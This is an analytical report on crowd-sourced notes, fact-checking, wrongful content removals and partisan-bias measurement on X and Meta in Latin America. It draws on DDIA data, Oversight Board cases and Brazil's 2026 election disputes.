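In July 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) published an analysis of the 1.76 million notes that people had submitted to X since January 2021. About 1.12 million were in English and 165,000 (9.3%) were in Spanish. Stewart and colleagues later counted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025, including 62,753 in Spanish.

| Source and period | English notes published | Spanish notes published |
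|---|---|---|
| DDIA, January 2021 to March 2025 | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| DDIA, 2023 only | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| DDIA, early 2025 only | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Stewart and colleagues, September 2024 to June 2025 | 7.81% | 9.15% |

Spanish notes look much worse over the whole period, but those figures combine years in which the success rates for Spanish and English moved in opposite directions. Spanish notes only became common in 2023, when X opened the programme to contributors in Spain, Mexico and other Latin American countries, and few of the notes succeeded at first. English notes did well that year, but their success rate then fell as contributors wrote more notes than others could rate. The whole-period figures of 4.7% and 7.1% are therefore out of date as a measure of the current gap. Both studies found a higher rate for Spanish in the most recent period they covered.

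Stewart and colleagues probably give the better estimate for that period. DDIA downloaded its data on 14 March 2025, two days after the last note in the set, so many recent notes had had little time to collect ratings. Stewart and colleagues allowed at least two weeks for ratings, after which X normally locks a note's status. The extra time may explain part of the difference between their 9.15% and DDIA's 7.1%.

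The two teams also used different software to identify languages. DDIA reports 8,000 to 11,000 Spanish notes a month in 2024, while Stewart and colleagues' total works out to about 6,300 a month. Their software assigned a language to every note, even when its confidence was low. When they kept only notes whose language was identified with at least 90% confidence, Spanish fell from the second to the fourth most common language. The difference between 9.15% for Spanish and 7.81% for English is small enough that a better language detector could change it.

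Portuguese had a higher publication rate than either, at 12.95% of notes, although Brazil and most Spanish-speaking countries joined at about the same time. The data do not show why, but Portuguese notes could be better, Brazilians might rate more notes, or their notes might more often deal with scams than with politics.

One set of DDIA's figures is unusable. It reports that 58,859 Spanish notes, or 15%, had never received a rating by early 2025. Those numbers imply a total of about 392,000 Spanish notes, more than twice the 165,000 DDIA counted. The English figures of 77,108 notes and 17% don't fit its total for English either. DDIA also reports that 37% of the Spanish notes submitted in 2024 went unrated, compared with 8% of the English ones. If that is roughly right, Spanish had a serious shortage of raters that year. But since the counts are wrong somewhere, these percentages also need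 checking against the raw data.

### Nineteen notes a day

Spanish gets less coverage than English despite a similar publication rate. Based on Stewart and colleagues' figures, X published about 5,700 Spanish notes in ten months, or 19 a day for Spain, Latin America and Spanish speakers elsewhere, compared with about 32,300 in English, or 107 a day.

Few people write the Spanish notes that appear. Stewart and colleagues counted 18,802 people who wrote at least one in those ten months. DDIA found that only 13.7% of Spanish-language contributors had ever had a note published, compared with 18.5% in English. The most active Spanish-language contributor had submitted 913 notes, mostly about Nicolás Maduro, and X had published 10.7% of them. In a smaller country, coverage of an election could depend on whether a handful of volunteers were available.

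But these counts don't show that X labels a smaller share of Spanish falsehoods than of English ones. That would require knowing how many false posts there were in each language, and the public data contain the notes but not the posts they refer to. If there were also 5.6 times as many false posts in English, coverage would be equal. Spanish coverage could be poor even with a high publication rate, if Spanish-speaking contributors wrote notes only about obvious fakes that everyone could agree on.

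Researchers could measure the gap by taking a sample of X posts that fact-checkers had already rated false, half in Spanish and half in English, and checking how many carried a note and how long the notes took to appear. They would have to match the posts across the two languages by topic and popularity, because viral posts attract more contributors than obscure ones in either language.

### Does a note really take 14 days?

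DDIA found that the average time from submitting a note to publishing it fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in early 2025. LatamChequea cites this figure as the time a note takes to appear on a post.

DDIA's average of 14 days probably overstates how long notes take to appear. It measured the time until a note was published "in a definite way", but X can show a note before its status is final. X normally locks the status after two weeks, so the average may partly reflect that rule. Other studies cited by the Oversight Board found average delays of 26 hours and 65.7 hours, the latter counted from the original post. None of these averages is specific to Spanish, where a shortage of raters could make the delay longer.

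Even a 26-hour delay is too long on the last day of a campaign. A note published 26 hours after the court complaint about the fake Macri video would have appeared after the polls in Buenos Aires had closed.

During a disaster or riot, there is even less time to add notes. The Oversight Board cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note. Some of those posts may not have been false, so this doesn't measure recall, but one note is very little for accounts whose posts drew more than 430 million views.

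### Notes written by AI

X now lets AI programs write notes. Mündges cites a report by the publication Indicator that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Earlier automation was much less successful. The most active English-language contributor in DDIA's data was apparently a program that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and X had published only 3.1% of them.

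AI writers could help with Spanish, since a program can write a note about a Honduran tally sheet as easily as one about an Ohio ballot. But people still have to rate the notes, and adding thousands more could lengthen the queue. If Spanish notes already lack raters, X would gain more from recruiting raters in Honduras or Paraguay than from adding AI writers.

AI notes also bring new risks. The Oversight Board warned that someone could tune a model to favour one side while sounding neutral, and that many similar models might crowd out minority views. It also cited research showing that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress accurate notes they target. AI makes it cheaper to run the accounts needed for such a campaign.

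Meta told the Board that it does not plan to allow AI note writers. Contributors may use AI for help, but a person has to submit the note. This rule will be difficult to enforce if people paste in a chatbot's text, and their notes could repeat its errors. Meta requires every note to include a link, so raters who click it would at least catch an invented source.

### Meta's results in the United States

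Meta has published notes only in the United States. In September 2025 it reported about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 written notes, of which it had published around 6%. A year later it announced more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the country had seen a note in July 2026.

Mündges compares the 50,000 US notes with the 49.34 million labels in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the EU figure includes every copy of a post and the US figure counts each note once. He also writes that every copy has to go through the whole process again. However, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated on 9 September 2026, its software finds identical or nearly identical posts in the same app and asks contributors whether the note fits them too. If enough agree, Meta adds it. This extra vote, which fact-check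 labels do not need, may prevent some wrong matches but takes time.

Indicator tested coverage more directly by looking for notes on posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the fact-checking programme, and that its notes need time to become established. Meta's claim and the 3.0% finding can both be true if contributors write many notes but choose different posts from those that professionals check. That would help with some topics, but would do little for an election official dealing with a fraud rumour. The 3.0% figure should not be applied to Latin America, where contributors,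 fact-checkers and rumours are all different. It does show that contributors can write many notes and still cover very few of the posts that professional fact-checkers consider important.

### Meta's case

In a March 2025 statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it preferred notes mainly because it expected them "to be less biased" than the fact-checking programme and to work at a greater scale. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had accused fact-checkers of political bias that January. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, which may make it look fairer to readers. The Oversight Board cites research in which people saw notes as more legitimate than generic warning labels.

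Contributors can also add notes to politicians' posts and to opinions, which fact-check labels can't cover, so the Peruvian candidate who falsely claimed the count was rigged could receive a note. This is a substantial advantage in an election, as long as supporters of both sides are willing to approve the note.

Another difference is that Meta does not limit a post's reach when it adds a note. This protects people whose posts receive a mistaken or unfair note, and the Board considered it a proportionate way to treat misleading posts that aren't dangerous enough to remove. But it also leaves the reach of false posts unrestricted, and readers have to notice the note and open it for details. Andreou and Sirivianos cite evidence that notes reduce resharing on X once they appear, but by then a viral post may already have reached most of its audience.

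### Fact-checkers' case against replacement

LatamChequea accepts notes as an addition to fact-checking but opposes using them to replace it. Its main argument, made in a comment to the Oversight Board, is that the region lacks the conditions notes depend on (LatamChequea, 2025). Political polarisation makes agreement harder. Some areas have no local news outlet, and some governments withhold public information, so contributors have little to link to. In authoritarian countries, people may be too frightened to contradict the government.

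The argument about fear is strong. Meta keeps contributors' names off their notes, but the Board said it lacked the technical details to judge whether contributors' identities would be safe from a government. Meta also removes a contributor's published notes when they leave the programme, and permanently deletes them after 30 days. If a Venezuelan quit because the police had started asking questions, Meta would remove every note they had published.

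LatamChequea also argues, less convincingly, that poor schooling makes it unrealistic to expect large parts of the population to correct complex misinformation. Crowd notes don't need that many contributors. Fewer than 19,000 people wrote all the Spanish notes on X in ten months. It matters more whether enough of them live in Bolivia or Guatemala and disagree about politics.

Fact-checkers also argue that notes depend on their work. Stewart and colleagues found that only 3.3% of Spanish notes linked to an IFCN-certified fact-checker, although others may have cited news reports that relied on one. X published 10.8% of the notes with such a link and about 9.1% of the rest (calculated from their results). The gap was wider in English, at 13.75% against about 7.6%. Links to fact-checks may make notes more convincing, or people may add them to notes about claims that are easier to settle. Either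 way, the benefit looks modest in Spanish.

The financial threat to fact-checkers is easier to establish. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024, and only 26.7% of IFCN signatories received nothing from it. In an IFCN survey, 30% expected to publish less because of Meta's decision and 8% said they might close. Meta renewed its contracts for 2026, reportedly for less money. LatamChequea's members have an interest in keeping the programme, which is a reason to check their figures but doesn't make their arguments wrong. If those members closed, tip lines and chatbots that depend on their archives would have fewer new fact-checks to send.

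On 12 November 2026, the Mexican fact-checker Verificado published an appeal by colleagues from 20 countries for platforms, governments and funders to protect reliable information in the region (Verificado, 2026).

### The Oversight Board's conditions

Meta had asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded notes beyond the United States. It did not ask whether to keep fact-checking, and the Board's opinion of 26 March 2026 made no recommendation on that. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), an AFP report, describes the Board as warning that notes were not an adequate replacement. That is stronger than the opinion itself, in which the Board expressed serious doubts about notes as the main response to harmful misinformation but neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

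The Board wrote that notes could be useful during elections where the press is free and people can speak without fear. It said Meta should not introduce notes before or during a major election where political institutions face serious risks and Meta's safeguards are insufficient. It advised against introducing them at all in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also wanted Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks at first, and repressive countries until Meta could show that contributors would be safe.

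Meta admitted to the Board that it had no rules for adapting or suspending notes in a crisis. This is a serious omission in a region with frequent earthquakes and floods. Like a fact-check, a note can go out of date within hours, and after submitting it, its author can delete it but can't edit it.

In June, Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the recommendation "in part". It promised to consider the Board's criteria, including when to delay a launch because of an election, without committing to delay any launch.

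### The test in 16 countries

On 9 September 2026, Meta opened registration for contributors in 16 countries, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela, but not Brazil. Contributors can write notes, but the public can't see them during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta says it will consider publishing notes and moving away from fact-checking in these countries once it is confident the system works well.

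The list of countries is hard to reconcile with the Board's advice. According to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, the IFCN said that Nicaragua has abolished elections and detains dissidents, that El Salvador and Ecuador have well-documented disinformation networks, and that Venezuela has long been unstable. Meta did not answer this criticism directly. The risk to contributors begins with the test because Meta already holds data on who wrote and rated each note, even though a test without public notes is not yet a launch.

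A day after the announcement, the Oversight Board (2026) said that some of the test countries had the risk factors it had described and that it had not yet received Meta's criteria for moving from testing to launch. It also went further than in March and urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Mündges asks what share of notes Meta would have to publish, and how quickly, for the test to count as a success. The announcement set no such targets and gave no timetable. In the US, Meta began publishing notes only three weeks after testing started, and closed its fact-checking programme there at the same time.

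Since both systems are now running in the same countries, Meta could compare them on the same posts. For every post that a Latin American fact-checker rates false, it could record whether contributors had written an accurate note, whether that note would have qualified for display, and how many hours each system took. It could then publish the results by country and topic, with elections and emergencies listed separately. The test could show whether a note would have been ready before the polls closed, but not whether readers would have believed it, because the notes would be hidden.

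## Wrongful removal and false labelling: the case records

Readers can still judge a post that carries a label or note, but when a post is removed, often only its author knows. Most of what outsiders know about wrongful removals in Latin America comes from case records. The Oversight Board's are the most detailed, because the Board can question Meta about a single post and publish the answers.

### The cartoon of the police crest

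In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the National Police crest, but showed three officers with batons kicking and beating someone on the ground, and included the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Meta's software deleted the comment in January 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

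A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to Meta's matching bank for criminal organisations, which are covered by its "Dangerous Individuals and Organizations" rule. When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down but cited its rule on violence and incitement instead. It later admitted that the cartoon broke neither rule.

Neither of these is a misinformation rule. Nobody had rated the cartoon false, and a drawing of policemen beating a man is not really a claim a fact-checker could rate.

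Only three people had viewed the comment before Meta removed it, so that removal alone would have done little harm, but the bank also deleted other copies of the cartoon. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the comment came down, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case. Meta took it out only after the Board asked, and then reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties on people's accounts.

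The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost their appeals at Meta, since people generally have to lose there before they can go to the Board. Meta therefore corrected the bank because of an appeal it had wrongly rejected, whereas its 210 correct decisions restored individual posts.

### From one entry to many removals

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US civil liberties group, explained the likely mechanism in a comment to the Board. Software turns the banned image and every picture it checks into short strings of characters, called hashes. If two hashes match, it treats the pictures as the same.

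An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same after small edits. A simple one shrinks a picture to 64 squares and records 1 for each square that is lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. The software might treat two pictures as a match if they differ in no more than six of the 64 digits. A watermark would rarely change more than six, but a large caption across the picture might.

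The software doesn't assess whether the image breaks a rule, because a person has already decided that. It also doesn't assess why someone posted it. A bank can scan old posts as well as new uploads, which explains how a comment from 2020 could be removed in 2022.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered a bank of this type. If each reviewer wrongly approved 5% of harmless images for the bank, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve the same one 0.25% of the time. But reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Two people who don't recognise the police crest, or who have the same misleading instructions, may both take the cartoon for a gang's emblem.

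### What the 98% measures

Of the 215 appeals over one cartoon, 210 succeeded, a rate of 98%. This rate doesn't measure how often all of the bank's removals, or all of Meta's removals, were wrong.

Suppose a bank removed N posts, 215 authors appealed and 210 won. Without any information about the posts whose authors didn't appeal, and assuming that reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrongful removals could be anywhere in this range:

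210 / N ≤ share of wrongful removals ≤ (N − 5) / N

If N were 10,000, the share of mistaken removals could be anywhere from 2.1% to 99.95%. People whose harmless posts are removed probably appeal more often than people who posted a gang's propaganda, so the success rate among appeals probably overstates that share. But many people with good grounds never appeal, particularly if the post is an old comment they have forgotten.

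The error rate for the cartoon was 100%, rather than 98%, because every copy showed the same permitted image and Meta reversed every removal. The five failed appeals should therefore have succeeded. This rate applies to only one image, and the same bank may have held thousands of others that belonged there.

The total number of cartoon removals would have shown how many removals a single entry can cause. The Board knew the total and called it significant, but Meta did not let the Board publish it, arguing that it would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The total alone would not be enough to calculate a false positive rate, which also requires the number of legitimate posts that the software left up.

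The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a larger count, from Meta's early 2022 report that it had restored more than 413,000 items after a fault in its matching technology. The Center took this to mean that more than 400,000 items had wrongly entered the matching bank. But the figure is for restored posts, and a much smaller number of bank entries could have led to their removal.

The Oversight Board's decisions can't be used to calculate an error rate either. The Board overturned Meta in 82% of its decisions in the second half of 2023, according to its *H2 2023 Transparency Report*. However, 26 of the 43 decisions were summaries of cases in which Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board contacted it. If all 26 count as overturned, the Board overturned Meta in about nine of the other 17. The Board also chooses cases that raise a problem worth examining, so they are not a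 random sample of removals.

### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images with many successful appeals, limit how long a mistaken entry can stay in a bank, and publish the rate of mistaken entries for each rule.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that the company expected more of its teams to adopt. The circuit breaker suspends action on an image after a few successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals, so that people can review the entry. For some established image banks, staff identify images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta (2023) added in a quarterly update that some banks now required at least three trained reviewers to agree before adding an image, and that some teams received alerts when removals of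 a newly added item suddenly rose.

A circuit breaker would probably have caught the cartoon, since nearly everyone who appealed won. It works less well when a bank scans old posts, because the software may delete thousands of copies before anyone appeals. Meta's descriptions don't include the number of appeals needed to trigger it.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list updated on 5 June 2026, marks the first recommendation as partly implemented and closed. The second, on time limits, was still in progress more than three and a half years after Meta's first response. Meta refused the third, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a reason to publish the results of both steps. In the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 posts but left the bank's mistake in place.

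Some evidence suggests the alerts became a working system. When the Board recommended in 2025 that Meta detect sudden rises in mistaken removals involving banned symbols, it cited the system Meta had built after the cartoon case as a model. But neither the list nor the earlier updates show how long a mistaken image now stays in a bank.

### Why the mechanism matters for misinformation

Meta removes misinformation likely to contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm, a policy that has not changed, according to its report on the second half of 2025. If a reviewer mistakenly added a genuine evacuation map to the database of content to remove during a flood, software could delete the map from every municipal page that posted it. Fact-check labels also spread to copies, so one mistaken rating can produce thousands of mistaken labels.

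Hash matching can confuse an altered document with the original. The forged Guatemalan tally sheet from 2023 differed from the genuine one only in part. When a hash reduces an image to 64 squares, changing a 1 to a 7 may not alter the hash at all. A platform that adds the forgery to its hash bank could therefore also delete the genuine sheet, which is the evidence that exposes the forgery. More detailed hashes reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because software that tolerates small edits will sometimes miss the one that distinguishes a forgery from the original.

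As with text classifiers, corrections would be at risk, because a fact-checker who debunks the forged sheet has to show it. A large "FALSO" stamp might change the hash enough for the fact-checker's post to avoid a match, but anyone else could alter the image the same way to keep the forgery online. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended automatic removal only for content that breaks the rules in every context, a standard that few pictures used in election rumours meet.

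In a case that Meta answered in August 2025, the Board itself recommended that the company attach its "High Risk" label to every post containing the same manipulated recording, and Meta agreed in part. This is reasonable, because labelling one copy of a fake Macri video and leaving a hundred others unlabelled would mislead people. It also makes the first decision much more important, because any mistake would be repeated on every copy. The Board suggested a separate fact-checking queue for items that are similar but not identical to ones already checked, so that a person could notice, for example, that the second of two similar tally sheets is real. Meta replied in February 2026 that it already did this.

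### Colombia in May 2021

Colombia's national strike began on 28 April 2021. In the first days of May, people found that Instagram stories about the protests and police violence had disappeared. Instagram blamed a worldwide technical fault, saying that an automatic update had made material reshared by several people appear to be missing, whatever its subject. The company apologised to people in Colombia, East Jerusalem and Indigenous communities who felt it had deliberately silenced them.

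According to this explanation, nobody had applied a misinformation rule or any other content rule. It is plausible because the fault affected unrelated subjects in several countries at once. But Colombians had no way to check it, and a fault unrelated to subject matter can still affect protesters most, since they tend to reshare the same few videos. Stories normally last only 24 hours, so even a short fault can take up much of the time people have to see them.

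The defence ministry and police also ran "cyber patrols", in which staff monitored social media posts about the protests and officials publicly labelled some of them as false. The government told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited in June, that it had spent 21,675 hours on this monitoring. It reported finding 154 false news stories, or about one every 141 hours, and more than 2,300 posts containing threats.

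These figures don't show how many of the 154 labels were correct, or that AI helped assign them. The defence ministry had a more serious conflict of interest than an electoral authority judging rumours about its own count, because the police belong to the ministry and many of the posts accused the police of violence. When the ministry labelled such a post false, one side of the dispute was denying the accusation. If a platform had treated the 154 labels as fact-checks, matching software could have applied the ministry's label to every copy of a video.

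The Center for Democracy & Technology cites a Reuters report that Colombian authorities had also asked platforms to remove content and accounts linked to dissident groups. The Center therefore asked whether the government had played any part in adding the police cartoon to Meta's image bank. Meta said a reviewer had added it by mistake.

### Other removals and the rules behind them

None of the regional cases in the table involved a misinformation rule. They show different ways software and people combine to make mistakes.

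| Case | Content | Rule Meta applied | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2020 | Instagram picture of breast cancer symptoms | Adult nudity | A classifier found and removed it |
| Colombia, 2021 | Video of a protest chant containing a slur | Hate speech | No automated removal established |
| Cuba, 2022–23 | Video urging women to join protests | Hate speech | A classifier flagged it, and reviewers removed it |

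The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a Brazilian case in which Meta's classifier missed the context of a picture about breast cancer. The picture combined eight photographs, five of which showed nipples. Meta's rules allowed such images for health education, and the words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. In July 2021 Meta improved its software's ability to recognise such clues. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed. Some of these may still have broken the rules, so the figure does not show how many wrongful removals were prevented.

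In the Colombian protest video, the marchers mocked President Iván Duque with a chant that included "marica", which was on Meta's list of banned slurs. The word can be a homophobic insult, but many Colombians use it to address their friends. The Board ruled that the video should stay up because of the public interest in the protests. A list of banned words has the same weakness as a matching bank, because once a word is on the list, the way a particular post uses it may hardly affect whether the post is removed. The Board later found that mistakes involving such lists were harming news reporting in countries about to vote. Meta then carried out a faster review of the lists for those countries.

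The Cuban case shows that human review does not guarantee a correct decision. In the video, a woman criticised Cuban men for failing to resist repression and compared them to animals. A classifier for hostile speech flagged it, so the several people who reviewed it received it as possible hate speech. Reviewers took the insults literally as an attack on men, and after a long delay for extra checks, Meta removed the video about seven months after its publication. The Board overturned the decision in October 2023.

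In a Peruvian case from the same year, Meta removed a figurative threat against President Pedro Castillo under its rule on violence and incitement. Meta later took the ruling in that case into account before restoring an Iranian post that also used violent language figuratively. Correcting one error can therefore improve other decisions, though far more slowly than a mistaken entry in a bank spreads.

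Such mistakes do the most harm to reporters under authoritarian governments. In January 2026 Meta agreed to implement part of a Board recommendation to give journalists' pages in repressive regions an additional review before enforcement. The Board also wanted Meta to stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, but Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible.

### A general's speech that stayed online

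In Brazil, Meta made the opposite mistake. On 3 January 2023, two days after Lula took office, a Facebook user posted a video in which a general called on people to go to the Congress and the Supreme Court. Text on the video urged viewers to come to Brasília and besiege "the three powers". The video also showed a demand for the "source code", a slogan of people who claimed the voting machines were rigged.

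Four users reported the video a total of seven times. Five moderators reviewed it and left it up. On 8 January, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Meta removed the video on 20 January, after the Board selected the case.

The rule at issue was again the one on violence and incitement. Meta only had to decide whether the video called for people to force their way into public buildings, not whether the voting machines were rigged. Brazil was already under special measures because of the risk of violence, so the reviewers should have known the context. Misjudging this video, which had about 18,000 views, was much more dangerous than misjudging a cartoon with three views, although nobody has shown that the video brought a particular person to Brasília.

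After such a failure, a platform may want to make its classifiers stricter. Meta did this in Israel and Gaza in October 2023 by lowering the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts. The Board found that this reduced the chance of missing harmful content but also led to the removal of permitted posts about the conflict. In one case, software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at a hospital and rejected the user's appeal.

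### Both kinds of error in one campaign

On 10 October 2026, during Brazil's presidential race, Lula's campaign accused Meta before the electoral court (TSE) of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign also cited an automatic translation that turned "futuro presidiário" ("future prisoner") into "future president" (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

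On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or risk a fine of 500,000 reais a day. It also gave the company 24 hours to investigate 255 Instagram profiles suspected of using AI to promote Bolsonaro and attack Lula, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta apurar 255 perfis de IA* (2026). Meta removed irregular profiles and admitted that it had wrongly blocked advertisements and miscounted views, according to Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula*.

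Meta blamed technical errors and did not claim that Lula's posts had broken a misinformation rule. *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Meta said it had fixed the problems and that some had also affected Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which weakened Meta's explanation, and that the company had not explained how its AI tool handled content about each of them. Federal prosecutors sued Meta on 21 October over arbitrary blocks and restrictions.

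Wallace also reports, citing the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, that Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. That would show unequal treatment, but not that anyone intended it. Lula won the run-off on 25 October with 51.8% of valid votes. By early November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

Meta described 17 measures to the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This safeguard is useful in the last days of a campaign, but it protects two campaigns that have lawyers. The Colombian who posted the cartoon waited about a month.

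### When the reviewer is also a program

Meta has been replacing many of its human reviewers with large language models. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, writes that the models handled about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

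That average may hide differences between languages. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told The Guardian the systems handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that people find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta rejected the criticism. It could settle the question for Spanish by publishing error rates by language and country, including how often appeals overturned the models' decisions.

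A lower average error rate would not necessarily prevent another case like the cartoon. Human reviewers decided 210 of the 215 appeals correctly, and those successful appeals set off the alert. A model given the same picture and instructions 215 times would probably produce nearly the same decision each time. If it classified the cartoon correctly, all 215 people would get their posts back. If it misclassified the police as a gang, almost nobody would win, and an alert based on successful appeals would not go off. Meta could reduce this risk by sending the first few appeals over any banked image to people who know the country.

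## Partisan bias: how to measure it and what surveys and experiments show

Both main campaigns in Brazil's 2026 race complained that Meta had treated them unfairly. Judging such complaints means checking for partisan bias, a systematic difference in how a tool or fact-checker treats equally accurate content from different political sides. If one party is less truthful than another, a fair checker will mark it down more often. Researchers have looked for partisan bias in human fact-checkers and asked readers what they think of those fact-checkers, but they have hardly tested the automated tools that newsrooms and platforms use in Latin America.

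### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can begin when a fact-checker collects claims. According to Chequeado, nearly half of its fact-checks come from content its community submits. If a party's opponents are more eager than its supporters to report suspicious posts, the newsroom will see more of that party's falsehoods, even if its staff are fair. A program that scans a fixed list of news outlets has the same problem if the list leans to one side.

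Someone then chooses which of the collected claims to check. Chequeado, for example, focuses on the highest officials, so it will tend to check the party in power more than the opposition. That policy is defensible, but if it fully explains the gap, the gap should reverse when the government changes.

Both the verdict and the penalty that follows it can be biased. Meta exempts politicians' own speech from fact-checking, so it treats a party whose leader spreads a rumour more leniently than one whose supporters spread it.

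Bias at one stage affects the final outcome. Suppose a newsroom sees 60% of one party's false posts and 30% of another's, and from then on treats both parties identically. The share of false posts that end in a penalty will be twice as high for the first party, but an audit of the verdicts alone would not show this difference.

### Why counting flags doesn't work

Suppose two parties post 1,000 claims each, and 20% of Party A's claims and 10% of Party B's are false. A tool has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both parties. The last column shows the results if the false positive rate for Party B rises to 10%.

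| | Party A | Party B | Party B, biased tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Accurate claims | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| False claims flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Accurate claims flagged | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| Total flags | 200 | 125 | 170 |
| Precision | 80% | 64% | 47% |

The fair tool flags Party A 60% more often than Party B only because Party A made more false claims, so the gap is not evidence of bias. The biased tool wrongly flags twice as many of Party B's accurate claims as the fair tool does, which narrows the gap in total flags from 75 to 30. If its false positive rate for Party B rose to 13.3%, both parties would have 200 flags. A regulator who demanded equal numbers of flags would in effect require the tool to treat Party B unfairly.

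Precision is misleading too. Even with the fair tool, 36% of the flags on Party B are wrong, compared with 20% for Party A, because Party B makes fewer false claims. A test for bias should instead compare recall and the false positive rate between the parties.

To distinguish a false positive rate of 5% for one party from 10% for another with reasonable confidence, a tester needs about 430 accurate claims from each. Someone also has to establish which claims are accurate, preferably without knowing who made them.

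For claims whose truth doesn't depend on the speaker, a simpler test is to attribute the same sentence about inflation to a Peronist and then to a libertarian, and see whether the tool's verdict changes. If the changes consistently favour one side, the tool is biased. There appear to be no public results from such tests, or public error rates by party, for Chequeabot, the WhatsApp chatbots or the platforms' classifiers in Latin America.

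### What human checkers choose and how they rate it

The evidence on human checkers is better, though still limited. Researchers who analysed the work of RedCheq, a fact-checking network in Colombia, concluded that it was ideologically impartial in checking content from the parties competing in the elections. But an analysis of published checks leaves out claims the network did not check, and it can't give an error rate unless someone rechecks the published ones.

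A study of the Spanish fact-checker Newtral's output from 2018 to 2022 found no significant differences between parties in the verdicts, but it did find that Newtral checked the conservative Partido Popular more than other parties. The party was in opposition for the whole period, so a policy of watching the government can't explain the extra attention. Its politicians may have made more checkable claims, or Newtral's staff may have been more inclined to doubt them.

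In a separate study based on interviews with Newtral's staff, researchers found that journalists applied the verification protocols so loosely that verdicts partly depended on chance. Random errors of this kind aren't bias, since they can affect any party, but they make a real bias harder to detect.

Vinhas and Bastos (2023), in *The WEIRD Governance of Fact-Checking and the Politics of Content Moderation*, interviewed 37 experts from 35 organisations in 27 countries. They found that some fact-checkers balance the number of checks on each side to manage the expectations of partisan users. This may reduce complaints, but if one party makes twice as many false claims as the other, equal numbers of checks give it an advantage.

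Poynter reported on research in which a 21-year-old economics student in Argentina criticised Chequeado for seeming to spread its checks equally among the political forces. Participants still tended to trust Chequeado more than traditional media, partly because it is a non-governmental organisation.

### The critics' case and the checkers' reply

Mark Zuckerberg's accusation that fact-checkers were politically biased is the best known, but there are more careful criticisms. Amado and Waisbord (2025), in *Faith in fact-checking*, argue that facts come from institutions with their own interests, so a check is only as neutral as its data. They cite research suggesting that the government is the main source for checks in Spanish-speaking Latin America, which means a government's claims can be checked against its own information.

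If that is right, the resulting tilt favors whoever holds office rather than consistently favoring the left or the right. It matters most where official data are unreliable. A Venezuelan fact-checker can't reliably check claims against inflation figures that the state withholds or distorts.

Amado and Waisbord also note that fact-checkers disagree about which statements to select and struggle to agree on verdicts when politicians speak ambiguously. Amado and Waisbord compare the movement to a franchise, whose members share procedures and agendas because much of their money comes from a few companies and foreign agencies. Meta said in 2022 that it had invested more than $100 million since 2016. Such funding makes fact-checkers dependent, but it doesn't show which party they favour. A critic would need to compare error rates to show that, which the review doesn't do.

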